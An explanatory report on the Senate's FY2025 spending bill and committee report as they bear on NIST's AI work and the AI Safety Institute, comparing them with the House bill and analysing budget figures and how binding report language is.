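# The US Senate's Fiscal Year 2025 Spending Bill and Report on NIST's AI Work and the AI Safety Institute

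## How Congress funds NIST, and what the AI Safety Institute had in early 2024

In July 2024 the US Senate Appropriations Committee approved S. 4795, a bill to fund the Departments of Commerce and Justice and several science agencies for fiscal year 2025 (FY2025), which ran from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. In the accompanying report, S. Rept. 118-198, the committee supported funding for artificial intelligence (AI) work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, and told NIST to prioritize testing AI for large-scale catastrophic harm. NIST had recently set up the US AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced AI. The House committee's own bill included less money for NIST. Neither bill became law. In March 2025 Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution, which funds agencies mostly at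 the previous year's levels.

How much the Senate text could have helped the institute depends on the legal force of a committee report and on how little money the institute had to begin with.

### From the President's request to an act

The annual funding process starts with the President's budget, which proposes a sum for each agency. *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, by Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, notes that Congress may consider this plan but need not adopt it. The House and Senate appropriations committees then each draft their own appropriations bills, which let agencies spend stated sums for stated purposes once they become law. NIST's money is in the bill that covers Commerce, Justice and Science.

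A committee report accompanies each bill. It explains the amounts of money and instructs the agencies, often in far more detail than the bill. Subcommittee staff typically write the report at the direction of the subcommittee's chair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Bills*. Members can propose changes to the draft in committee but cannot amend the report directly on the floor. They can sometimes override it there by amending the bill (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

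A spending bill becomes law when the two chambers agree on a final text and the President signs it. Negotiators usually issue an explanatory statement alongside the act to settle differences between the House and Senate reports. Neither the reports nor the statement have statutory force unless the act incorporates their language by reference, but such language still affects how agencies interpret their funding (Aherne, 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*). Agencies also have a reason to comply because they must seek funding from the same appropriators the following year. In current practice, continuing resolutions that set funding by formula come with no report language, even when they last for the rest of the year.

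The FY2024 round shows that a committee bill can differ substantially from the final act. *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2024) gives the figures for the Department of Commerce as a whole. The administration requested $12.361 billion. The Senate committee's bill of July 2023 provided $11.143 billion, and the House text $9.620 billion. The final act, which President Biden signed on 9 March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year, provided $10.827 billion. This was closer to the Senate figure than to the House figure, but about $316 million below it. Patty Murray, chair of the Senate committee, had entered the accompanying statement in the Congressional Record four days earlier (Murray, 2024, *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray*).

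### NIST and its new institute

NIST was founded in 1901 and was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. It maintains the national standards of measurement, runs laboratories in Maryland and Colorado, and does not regulate anyone. Congress funds it through three accounts. One pays for manufacturing programmes and another for buildings. The third, the research account ("Scientific and Technical Research and Services"), pays for the laboratories and the work on AI. That work included a framework for managing AI risks, which NIST released in January 2023.

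On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave NIST many new tasks. Within days, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024, NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies and organisations to work with the institute.

*Department of Commerce*, a chapter of the White House's FY2025 budget, described a broad remit for the institute, covering guidelines, tools and benchmarks for evaluating and mitigating "dangerous capabilities", and tests including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave). The institute would also write technical guidance on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and watermarking AI-generated content. Regulators considering new rules could use that guidance, but the institute would have no power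 to impose it.

### The FY2024 money

The research account grew in FY2024, while the part of it that NIST could spend on its own programmes shrank. The difference lies in earmarks, sums that individual members of Congress reserve for outside projects and that pass through the agency's account. Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, a slide presentation of 11 June by the acting head of NIST's Program Coordination Office, separated the two:

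| $ million | FY2023 act | FY2024 act | FY2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research account | 953.0 | 1,080.0 | 975.0 |
| of which earmarks | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0.0 |
| of which laboratory money | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |

The account total and laboratory funding can move in opposite directions. The total rose by $127.0 million while laboratory funding fell by $33.3 million, or 3.7 percent. The FY2025 request would have reduced the total by $105.0 million but given the laboratories $117.8 million more.

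The institute's first money came from this smaller pot. In January 2024 four senators asked the Senate committee for an initial $10 million to establish the institute, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). In March they welcomed the inclusion of this funding. NIST would use it to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation and to support a joint research centre and the consortium, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

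That announcement left out two qualifications. First, the $10 million was a ceiling, so NIST could spend less and still comply. In the Senate Democrats' press release *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer spoke of "up to" $10 million and called it a down payment. Second, the money was not new. Szakal listed it as a reprogramming, meaning that NIST would move it from other purposes within the research account, which had $857.2 million left after the cut. The institute would get at most 1.2 percent of NIST's laboratory money, and other programmes would lose that amount. For the sum itself, a coalition letter posted by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) cites the joint explanatory statement, which does not have the force of law.

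Britain had started its own AI Safety Institute with £100 million, about $126 million. Kraprayoon and colleagues argued from this comparison that the United States was falling behind its allies in government expertise on AI testing, and that hiring leading researchers would cost far more than Congress had allocated so far.

### What NIST asked for in FY2025

The administration requested $47.7 million more for AI at NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* proposed adding this to an existing AI base of $35.0 million, for a total of $82.7 million, and increasing the number of positions from 28 to 72.

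NIST calculated that base before Congress had finished its FY2024 work. It projected the temporary continuing resolution then in force over a full year, which held the research account at $953.0 million. The base therefore does not reflect the final FY2024 act, which lowered laboratory funding and provided $10 million for the institute. NIST's plan to pay for the increase was also soon out of date. It proposed to remove $62.5 million in earmarks, which it treated as one-time spending. This would almost exactly cover the $61.6 million it wanted for AI and quantum science together. But lawmakers more than tripled the earmarks in the FY2024 act, which the President signed just as the budget was going to Congress.

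The AI request had two parts. The first was for the institute, which would work with industry, universities and civil society to develop guidelines, benchmarks and metrics and to evaluate AI risks. It would also run competitions and joint research, partly to encourage new methods of red-teaming and watermarking. The second was for wider AI research and testing at NIST, which covered research into better evaluations, the first stages of a testing infrastructure for current and advanced models, guidance on transparency, and help for organisations in applying the risk framework. NIST entered the whole $47.7 million increase under a portfolio for advanced communications, networks and data systems without dividing it between the two parts, so the submission has no separate budget line for the institute.

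The largest items in the cost breakdown were $14.0 million for grants and $13.45 million for research and development contracts. Together they made up well over half of the increase, so much of the work would have been done outside NIST. Communications, utilities and related charges came next at $5.1 million, followed by salaries at $4.3 million. The 44 new positions were for 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, ten social scientists, four programme managers and four administrative or technical support staff. NIST budgeted for only 33 full-time equivalents in the first year because posts take time to fill.

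NIST offered Congress a single measure of results, the number of benchmarks it would evaluate using newly developed AI testbeds. With the increase, the number would be three in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029. Without it, the number would be zero in every year, so NIST was in effect telling appropriators that the testbeds depended on new money. The number is a weak measure of safety because it counts benchmarks, which are tests, and would not show how many AI models NIST had examined or whether it had found anything dangerous in them.

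### The $65 million and the $50 million

The White House's fiscal year 2025 budget proposed $65 million for AI across the Department of Commerce. The largest identifiable part was NIST's $47.7 million. The Department of Commerce's *Budget in Brief Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) also lists $3 million for AI and other emerging technologies at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the President on communications policy, and $1.0 million for a chief AI officer and supporting staff.

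In its press release *President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Would Strengthen Commerce Department's Mission*, the Department of Commerce assigned the entire $50 million to the AI Safety Institute. It assigned another $8.8 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and $3 million to the telecommunications agency, for a total of $61.8 million. In May, Raimondo gave Senate appropriators another total, "an additional $62.1 million", of which $8.9 million was for the Bureau of Industry and Security (Raimondo (2024), in *Statement of Gina M. Raimondo*).

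These figures cannot be reconciled. Adding the money for the chief AI officer to the press release's list gives $62.8 million, still short of $65 million, and replacing the $50 million with NIST's own figure of $47.7 million widens the gap. The $50 million may be a rounding of $47.7 million, but NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, gave it to Congress as "$50.0 million" and said it was for both the executive order and the institute. NIST's detailed submission is the safest guide, and it supports an increase of $47.7 million for AI at NIST as a whole, with an unstated share for the institute. Any later promise to fund the institute at its "requested level" would therefore have been unclear without a specific figure.

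### The case to Congress in spring 2024

Locascio used that figure on 22 May 2024 before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NIST but does not write its appropriations. In her written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Laurie Locascio* (2024), she asked Congress to fund the request in full and devoted much of the text to NIST's buildings, where roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars.

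In her spoken answers, she said the FY2024 cuts had led to a hiring freeze, and that NIST had let go students and postdoctoral researchers who were working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical measurement and biology. Axios also reported her saying that NIST was on track to meet every deadline in the AI executive order, but that without additional funding for the institute it would be "very, very tough moving forward". The losses she described affected people who didn't work on AI, and are what one would expect when laboratory money falls by $33.3 million while pay and prices rise, though an agency head has every reason to make cuts sound painful. By then, House Republicans were planning to cut NIST's funding by a further 6 percent.

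On 23 April an unusually broad coalition wrote to the leaders of the Senate committee and its Commerce, Justice and Science subcommittee, urging them to provide the full $47.7 million. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that signed, said the coalition included more than 80 organisations and that the House also received a letter. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did the American Civil Liberties Union, the Free Software Foundation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long concerned with extinction risk from AI. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not sign under their own names.

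The signatories welcomed the $10 million for the institute but complained of an overall cut to NIST of more than 10 percent. NIST's total did fall from $1,627.3 million to $1,460.0 million, according to NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary. But that somewhat overstates the damage, because more than half of the drop was in earmarks, mostly for outside construction projects. Excluding earmarks, NIST's funding fell about 6 percent.

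The signatories based their case on standards, public trust and American technological leadership. They wrote about measuring the "capabilities, limitations, and potential risks" of AI systems and did not mention catastrophe. Some of them, such as the Center for AI Safety, focused almost entirely on catastrophic risk, but the letter had to make a case that IBM, Mastercard and the National Retail Federation would also sign. The Senate committee emphasized large-scale catastrophic harm three months later.

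## What the Senate bill and report offered and required

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved S. 4795 on 25 July 2024 by 26 votes to 3, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. The bill included $1,534.8 million for NIST, $74.8 million more than in FY2024. NIST's research account would get $1,064.2 million.

### A smaller account with more for the laboratories

The research account would have been $15.8 million smaller than in FY2024, but the laboratories would have had more to spend because the committee reserved much less of the account for earmarks. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024), sets aside $99.1 million for these outside projects, less than half of the FY2024 amount. That leaves $965.2 million for the laboratories, up $108.0 million, or 12.6 percent, from $857.2 million the year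 before.

The committee gave the account $89.2 million more than the President requested, but the request included no earmarks. For the laboratories, the Senate figure was $9.8 million below the request.

Spending the additional $47.7 million that NIST requested for AI would have taken 44 percent of the laboratories' increase, leaving $60.3 million to cover higher pay and prices, any hiring after the freeze, and the rest of NIST's research.

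The other two accounts provided no money for AI. The committee put $225.0 million into manufacturing programmes and $245.6 million into construction. Of the construction money, $135.6 million was for earmarked projects, which left $110.0 million for NIST's own leaking buildings.

### The scale of commands

Appropriators use a fairly settled vocabulary to tell agencies how much freedom they have. Aherne explains that they use words such as "supports", "encourages" and "urges" to leave an agency more flexibility, and usually use "directs", "instructs" and "shall" to ask for a specific action. They choose this wording deliberately. In a survey of congressional staff that Aherne cites, the lawyers who draft bills for the House and Senate said they also help draft appropriations reports, but not other committees' reports. For sums of money, appropriators can similarly set a minimum (a floor) or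 a maximum (a ceiling).

| Wording | What the agency should do | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| "not less than" a sum | Spend at least that much | How far to go above the floor |
| "up to" a sum | Spend no more than that | Any amount from zero to the ceiling |
| "directs" | Carry out a particular task | The method, and often the cost |
| "encourages" | Consider a course of action | Whether to do it at all |

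An instruction's legal force depends on whether it appears in the bill or the report, not on how strongly it is worded. S. 4795 would have required the International Trade Administration, another part of the Department of Commerce, to spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing trade duties against China. That minimum would have been legally binding if enacted, while the same words in the committee report would have been a firm but non-binding instruction.

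For FY2026, Congress used both a floor and a ceiling, asking for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for the institute's successor, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

### The passage on AI

The main AI passage, on page 28 of S. Rept. 118-198, begins by offering funding "up to the requested level" for AI research, standards and testing and for the AI Safety Institute. NIST could therefore have spent the whole amount or much less. The ceiling covered all of these activities together, so the institute had no guaranteed share.

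The ceiling was also not entirely clear, since "the requested level" could refer to NIST's whole AI budget or only to the increase it wanted. It most likely meant the increase of $47.7 million, the amount the April coalition had urged the committee to provide.

The committee then directed NIST to prioritize evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI for large-scale catastrophic harm. An evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. An audit checks a system, and sometimes its developer's procedures, against a set of criteria. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries. A model may refuse a dangerous request when a tester asks plainly but comply when the tester disguises it, so an evaluation without red-teaming can make a model look safer than it is.

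This direction was the most distinctive part of the passage. The President's budget had listed a wide range of tasks for the institute, while the committee ranked the work and put the gravest risks first. The priority did not set a share of the budget, so NIST could have kept its other AI work and defended many ways of dividing the money, as long as it could show that tests for catastrophic harm came first.

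Finally, the committee encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release, when developers can still fix or withhold them. If testers find a dangerous capability after release, users may have found it too, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) cannot take them back.

This was the weakest of the three commands, and NIST could not have carried it out alone. Testing unreleased models takes specialist staff, computing power and secure ways to handle valuable company property. Nothing in NIST's part of the bill would have required developers to provide their models, so even with ample funding, NIST could have tested only those that companies chose to share.

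The report also covered two related subjects, gene synthesis screening and facial recognition. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and screening means checking orders for sequences that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. This overlaps with the concern about catastrophic harm, since a person who used AI to design a pathogen might still need a company to make the DNA. Facial recognition is already in wide use, and its errors can harm individuals, for instance when police arrest the wrong person. The committee also asked the Department of Commerce to study on-chip export controls, which are features built into AI chips that could help enforce limits on where the chips go or who uses them.

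### What could make NIST comply

The bill's paragraphs on NIST do not mention AI. They give the research account a single sum for NIST's "necessary expenses", which NIST could spend in FY2025 or later. The passage on AI appears only in the report.

The committee incorporated only some parts of the report into the bill by reference. For NIST's earmarks, the bill requires payment of the amounts listed in a table in the report and forbids moving the money to any other purpose. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in 2008 that agencies must follow report language incorporated this way. The bill is less strict about the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's main account. If the agency departs from the report's amounts for specific activities, it must follow the notice procedure in section 505.

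NIST's research paragraph has such a clause only for the earmarks, so a small outside project in the earmark table would have had a stronger legal claim to its money than the AI Safety Institute.

Section 505 would still have applied to NIST, as to every agency in the bill. It requires an agency to notify the House and Senate appropriations committees 15 days before certain reprogrammings, including those that start or end a programme, reorganize or rename an office, or contract out work that federal employees do. An agency must also give notice before it increases an existing programme by more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less. The threshold for cuts is 10 percent.

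$500,000 is a low threshold for a sizeable programme. NIST put its existing AI work at $35.0 million, so a reprogramming that added 1.4 percent would have reached it. But section 505 requires only notice, not the committees' approval, though they could object.

Another provision would have let the Department of Commerce transfer up to 5 percent of any one of its appropriations to another, again with 15 days' notice. For NIST's research account, that is about $53.2 million, more than the increase NIST wanted for AI. The department could not have taken this money from the earmarks, so any transfer would have come from the laboratory money.

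Most of the pressure to comply is informal. Aherne cites a study that found the Food and Drug Administration followed most of the directives in its appropriations reports. Appropriators can also threaten to take away an agency's flexibility. The House committee warned in its report on the FY2021 Commerce, Justice and Science bill that if agencies did not respect its wishes, it could write detailed limits into law, under which "programs, projects, and activities become absolutes".

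Reports also help the committees avoid some of the procedural objections that members can raise against a bill, because neither chamber considers reports on the floor as legislation (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

The Senate's AI passage could also have survived without the House's explicit agreement. The explanatory statement for a final act usually includes instructions on how agencies should treat the earlier committee reports. Aherne quotes one from FY2023 under which the House report's language "carries the same weight" as the statement unless the statement specifies otherwise. With a similar clause for the Senate report, negotiators could have kept the AI passage by not addressing it in the statement.

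### If NIST had given the institute $5 million

If Congress had enacted S. 4795 as written, a decision by NIST to give the institute only $5 million would not in itself have broken the law. The bill set no figure for the institute, and NIST could have spent its laboratory money on any of its authorized work.

A court would probably not have used the report to fill the gap. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims considered a similar problem involving Job Corps, a federal training programme. An explanatory statement had directed the Department of Labor to give "due consideration" to existing contractors that performed well. The department opened one contract only to small businesses, which excluded the company that held it. The company sued, and the court dismissed its claims because the act itself only provided money and contained no rules for choosing contractors.

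Giving the institute $5 million would also have complied with the report's wording on money, which allowed funding "up to the requested level". The direction to prioritize catastrophic harm applied regardless of the institute's budget. NIST would have disregarded it if the institute had spent all its money on watermarking and nobody else at NIST had tested for catastrophic harm, whether the institute had received $5 million or $47.7 million. NIST could have followed the direction with a small institute by giving the tests to another of its laboratories.

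NIST could have violated section 505, depending on when it decided how to divide the money. If it had first assigned $47.7 million to the institute and then moved $42.7 million of that to quantum research, it would have had to notify the committees, because the move would have cut the institute's funding by about 90 percent and increased funding for quantum research by far more than $500,000. Section 505 makes money unavailable for such a reprogramming without notice, so spending the $42.7 million on quantum research would have been illegal unless NIST had notified the committees.

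It is less clear whether NIST would have needed to send a notice if it had chosen $5 million from the start. The institute's FY2024 money had been "up to" $10 million, a ceiling that doesn't establish how much it actually had, so $5 million would not necessarily have been a cut of half. The answer would also depend on whether the committees treated the institute as a programme in its own right or as part of NIST's AI work. A cautious agency would have sent the notice, since doing so takes little effort.

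The bill and report probably did not set a minimum for the institute's funding. NIST could have given the institute a tenth of what its supporters expected without breaking the law or contradicting what the report said about money. That would have angered some senators, who could have responded by setting a minimum in the following year's bill.

### Did the bill "fully fund" the institute?

The committee's majority staff described the bill much more confidently. On the day of the vote, the offices of Patty Murray and the subcommittee's chair, Jeanne Shaheen, issued the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* (2024), which said that the bill "fully funds" the President's request for the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk repeated the claim in its news report.

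The laboratories' funding increase was more than twice the $47.7 million that NIST wanted for AI, and the report allowed NIST to spend up to the requested level. NIST's leaders could have funded the institute from that increase if they had made it their first priority.

The summary's phrase "fully funds" suggests that the institute would have received a particular sum, but neither document provided for one. The bill contains no money specifically for AI. The report sets a maximum that also covers NIST's other AI work, and NIST had not specified in its budget submission how much of the increase was for the institute. The laboratories as a whole would also have received $9.8 million less than the President requested, so NIST could not have paid for everything in his budget for them. The summary lists carbon dioxide removal, quantum information science and cybersecurity among the fields that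 the research money would support, and these would have competed with AI for it. It would have been more accurate to say that the committee permitted NIST to fund the institute at the requested level.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that had lobbied for the money, came closer to this in its statement that day. Gastfriend (2024), the group's co-founder and executive director, wrote in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Inclusion of AI Funding in Senate Appropriations* that "the bill would allow NIST to use up to $47.7M" to expand and run the institute, and credited the group's request. He called the funding for NIST "especially promising" and urged Congress to keep it in the final act. He was less satisfied with the $206 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was $15 million more than the year before but less than the group wanted.

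"Would allow" and "up to" are accurate, but the permission was in the report, not the bill, and it covered NIST's AI research, standards and testing as well as the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation later described the money more broadly. Its *Policy Recommendations*, written for the Trump administration and the Congress that took office in January 2025, asked lawmakers to provide the same $47.7 million for NIST's "work on AI research, standards, and testing".

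## How the House bill differed

The House Appropriations Committee approved its own Commerce, Justice and Science bill, H.R. 9026, on 9 July 2024, 16 days before the Senate committee voted on S. 4795. In the accompanying report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (H. Rept. 118-582, 2024), the Republican majority said it wanted to freeze, reduce or eliminate funding for "non-essential activities" and limit increases to key national interests, including American leadership in research and technology to counter China.

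The committee exempted NASA and the National Science Foundation from its cuts and would have given both more than in FY2024. NIST's total would have fallen by $45.0 million, or 3.1 percent, about half the 6 percent cut that House Republicans had been planning in May.

### What the laboratories would have lost

The House bill's cut to NIST's own research was much larger than 3.1 percent. Of the research account's $1,003.0 million, the committee's report sets aside $245.7 million for "Scientific and Technical Research Projects". The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 9026* (2024) shows that these projects are earmarks. As in the Senate bill, the amounts come from a table in the report, which the House bill calls "Community Project Funding", the House's term for earmarks. That leaves $757.3 million for the laboratories.

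The account totals below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Some sums differ slightly because of rounding.

| $ million | FY2024 act | FY2025 request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,415.0 | 1,534.8 |
| Research account | 1,080.0 | 975.0 | 1,003.0 | 1,064.2 |
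| of which earmarks | 222.8 | 0.0 | 245.7 | 99.1 |
| of which laboratory money | 857.2 | 975.0 | 757.3 | 965.2 |

The two committees' research accounts differed by $61.2 million and their laboratory funding by $207.9 million. The House committee's larger earmarks accounted for about 70 percent of the difference in laboratory funding.

The House bill would have cut NIST's laboratory funding by $99.9 million, or 11.7 percent, from FY2024, three times the earlier $33.3 million cut that had already led to a hiring freeze. In written answers to members of the House science committee, NIST (2024) said that because Congress had passed the FY2024 act so late in the year, it had to absorb the earlier cut by finding savings in grants, contracts and travel that it had not yet committed. It planned to take $12.3 million from grants and similar awards, and it cancelled the tenth and last year of funding,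 worth $3.8 million, for a forensic science centre led by Iowa State University. House appropriators wrote that their bill had enough money to maintain the centre, but they did not say which other work NIST should give up to pay for it.

The committee correctly described the research account as $28.0 million above the President's request, but after earmarks the laboratories would have received $217.7 million less than he requested. The headline of the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024) likewise described "modest increases" for research at NIST.

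The House bill provided $200.0 million for NIST construction and reserved none of it for earmarks, while the Senate bill left $110.0 million for NIST's own buildings after earmarks. Excluding earmarks from both accounts, NIST's total would have risen slightly under the House bill, from $1,157.0 million to $1,169.3 million. In effect, the committee moved money from research to repairs. The state of NIST's buildings was a reason for this, but the shift left less money for new work on AI.

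### The House committee's instructions on AI

The paragraphs on NIST in H.R. 9026, like those in the Senate bill, do not mention AI. The House committee put its views on AI in four short passages of its report.

The most general passage supports AI research and measurement science "within NIST's core mission objectives", as authorized by three sections of existing law:

- Section 5301 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 gave NIST its basic mandate on AI, which includes supporting research and technical standards and developing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.
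- Section 5302 of the same act requires NIST to consult universities, companies, civil society and the public as it does this work.
- Section 10232 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 tells NIST to continue and expand its AI work, including standards for safe and trustworthy systems. It also allows NIST to set up testbeds that look for weaknesses in AI systems.

The other three passages are narrower. The committee encouraged NIST to continue work on "evaluation, auditing, and red-teaming" that advances both cybersecurity and biosecurity. On deepfakes, it encouraged research into detecting AI-generated audio. It also encouraged NIST to make sure its gene synthesis screening tools guard against pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

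The House and Senate committees therefore agreed more closely than one would think from the sums alone. Both wanted NIST to evaluate, audit and red-team AI, and both were worried about engineered pathogens. A pandemic caused by one would be a large-scale catastrophe, though the House committee did not use that word.

The Senate committee went further in three ways. It directed NIST to prioritize tests for large-scale catastrophic harm, while the House committee only encouraged NIST to continue existing work. The Senate committee also covered every kind of catastrophic harm, while the House committee requested red-teaming only for cybersecurity and biosecurity. Finally, only the Senate committee encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test models before release.

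The House report's section on NIST does not mention the AI Safety Institute or specify an amount for AI. The committee did recommend amounts for much smaller subjects: $22.0 million for forensic science, $8.0 million for training first responders to fly drones, and up to $4.5 million for research on attacks that extract secrets from a chip by measuring its power use. NIST could still have assigned the biosecurity work to the institute, but the report did not direct it to do so.

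### Could the clause on critical technologies have paid for AI?

However, the House committee praised NIST's research on "critical and emerging technologies", warned that China was redoubling efforts to deploy them, and recommended funding "up to the request" to advance that research. If these technologies included AI, the recommendation might have allowed NIST to spend the full $47.7 million increase it wanted.

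This broad reading is well supported. In its summary of the FY2025 request, NIST listed AI among the critical and emerging technologies in which it wanted the country to lead, along with semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum science and others. The committee's wording also echoes NIST's overview of its request for the previous year, which listed "advancing research in critical and emerging technologies" among the agency's activities. The passage refers to evaluation, measurement and standards for the "responsible and effective deployment" of these technologies, which fairly describes what NIST wanted to do with AI.

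The narrow reading relies on how the committee treated other fields elsewhere in the report. The committee recommended "up to the request" for quantum information science and for a list of cybersecurity activities, but said only that it "supports" the AI research. It could easily have repeated the phrase if it had wanted to offer the full AI request, because NIST's budget submission gave the AI increase its own line, next to $13.9 million for quantum science.

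But the narrow reading also has a problem, because it leaves unclear which request the committee meant. AI and quantum science were the only two programme increases that NIST requested in its research account. The narrow reading excludes AI, and quantum science already had its own passage. The committee may have been referring to NIST's existing programmes, or simply making a general statement of support.

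The broader reading of what the clause permitted is more plausible. NIST could have spent $47.7 million more on AI and cited the clause if an appropriator objected. But the clause would not have guaranteed any of that money, and it did not mention the institute.

The size of the account would have mattered more than the wording. The House committee may have given NIST permission to expand its AI work, but NIST would have had to make deep cuts elsewhere to do so. After an increase of $47.7 million for AI, the House bill would have left $709.6 million for everything else NIST's laboratories do, 17 percent less than their entire FY2024 budget, which already included some AI work. Under the Senate bill, NIST could have paid for the same increase and still had more for its other needs than in FY2024.

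### The institute's cost and legal basis

No act of Congress had created the AI Safety Institute, which NIST ran under its general authority. House appropriators tied their support for AI research to laws that Congress passed before the institute existed.

One could argue from this that Congress should decide what a new testing body is for before paying to expand it. The existing laws cover standards, measurement and a voluntary framework, but don't mention a government institute that tests companies' unreleased models. The counterargument is that testing is a form of measurement, that Congress had already told NIST to work on safe and trustworthy AI, and that the testbeds in the 2022 act are meant to find the kinds of failure the institute would look for. The institute also planned to issue only voluntary guidelines, so it would not have needed a regulator's powers. The case that its work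 fell within NIST's existing authority therefore looks fairly strong. The lack of a statute was a more serious weakness politically, because a later administration could reorganize or close the institute without Congress repealing a law.

Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, raised more practical doubts. After Locascio's hearing in May, he asked her in writing to explain the need for a "$50 million price tag" for the institute. He also asked why the institute had taken until 21 May, months after it was set up, to publish its vision document. His questions did not dispute NIST's authority to run the institute.

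NIST replied that foreign governments and private companies were investing billions of dollars in more advanced models, and that the US government needed its own experts and tools to judge the benefits and risks. The institute would start with a pilot for testing frontier models before deployment, and more money would let it turn the pilot into "a reliable apparatus" for that testing. The tests would cover areas such as cyber operations and chemical, biological and nuclear development. As for the vision document, the institute's director had been appointed only on 7 February, and NIST said it had needed the time since then to build a team and consult outsiders.

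The reply also gave a figure missing from NIST's budget submission. Of the $50 million, $40.1 million would go to the institute and $9.9 million to AI work in NIST's laboratory programmes. The institute's share is about four times its FY2024 ceiling of $10 million. NIST described the increase as $41.7 million, but its submission gave $47.7 million, and the lower figure may be a typing error. The answers mention events from October 2024, so neither appropriations committee could have relied on them when it approved its bill in July.

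### The best case for each approach

House appropriators had a reasonable case for restraint. They wrote that agencies should concentrate on "missions that serve the American people" and that Congress had to reverse unsustainable growth in government. For NIST, that would mean repairing its laboratories and funding work Congress had assigned it before expanding an institute that had published its strategy only seven weeks before the committee's vote. The committee also encouraged the biosecurity testing that many of the institute's supporters considered most urgent.

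But its own emphasis on China is a reason to spend more on NIST's research. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made this point in May, before the bill appeared. In a statement quoted by Axios, she said Congress had cut NIST instead of "putting our money where our mouth is" on competition with China, and seemed ready to cut it again. The House committee wrote that NIST's work on critical technologies would only grow in importance, yet it cut funding for the laboratories that do this work by more than a tenth.

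Another advantage of the Senate approach was that it matched money to instructions, since a pilot cannot become a permanent testing programme without steady funding. Its weakness was that Congress had to trust NIST to divide the money well.

### Why the House committee did not name the institute

It is clearer why the House proposed less overall spending than why it did not mention the institute. A 2023 law had limited the growth of defense and nondefense spending to 1 percent in FY2025. The American Educational Research Association's update *House and Senate Move Forward on FY 2025 Appropriations Process* (2024) reports that House appropriators kept strictly to those limits, while leading Senate appropriators from both parties agreed to add $13.5 billion in emergency nondefense money. CRA attributed the Senate committee's higher figures to a larger allocation for the bill.

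The Senate's Commerce, Justice and Science bill contained $4.5 billion of emergency money, slightly more than the $4.3 billion difference between the two bills. None of it went to NIST's research account, though it made the rest of the bill easier to fund. House appropriators chose how to divide NIST's research account, so the spending limits do not explain why they gave so much of it to earmarks.

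No comparable explanation exists for the missing name, so the two possible reasons given here are inferences. The committee may have left the name out partly because the institute had no statute behind it, since the committee was careful to cite the laws behind NIST's AI research. The institute's link to President Biden may also have mattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2024) describes the $47.7 million as money for tasks that his executive order on AI had given NIST, and the House bill would have blocked several of his other orders.

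Some evidence suggests that House appropriators were not outright hostile to the AI Safety Institute. They usually said so when they opposed a NIST programme, and their list of "Programs Not Supported" includes NIST's climate change centre, greenhouse gas measurements and diversity initiative, but not the institute. The report's summaries of sections 501 to 590, which contain most of the bill's policy restrictions, do not name the institute or the AI order, although two of the summaries refer only to "certain offices and programs".

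House Democrats did not mention AI or the institute in their dissent. Rosa DeLauro and Matt Cartwright, who wrote the minority views, said that they "must vehemently oppose" the bill, and criticized its treatment of law enforcement, climate science, trade, civil rights and abortion. They objected to the ban on funding for NIST's climate change centre.

Negotiators could have reached a deal on the Senate's AI instructions, because nothing in the House committee's AI passages contradicts them. Funding would have been harder to settle. If negotiators had chosen the midpoint between the two bills' laboratory funding, NIST would have received about $861 million. That would have been an increase of only $4 million over FY2024, far less than the $47.7 million NIST wanted for AI.

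## What the full-year continuing resolution put in their place

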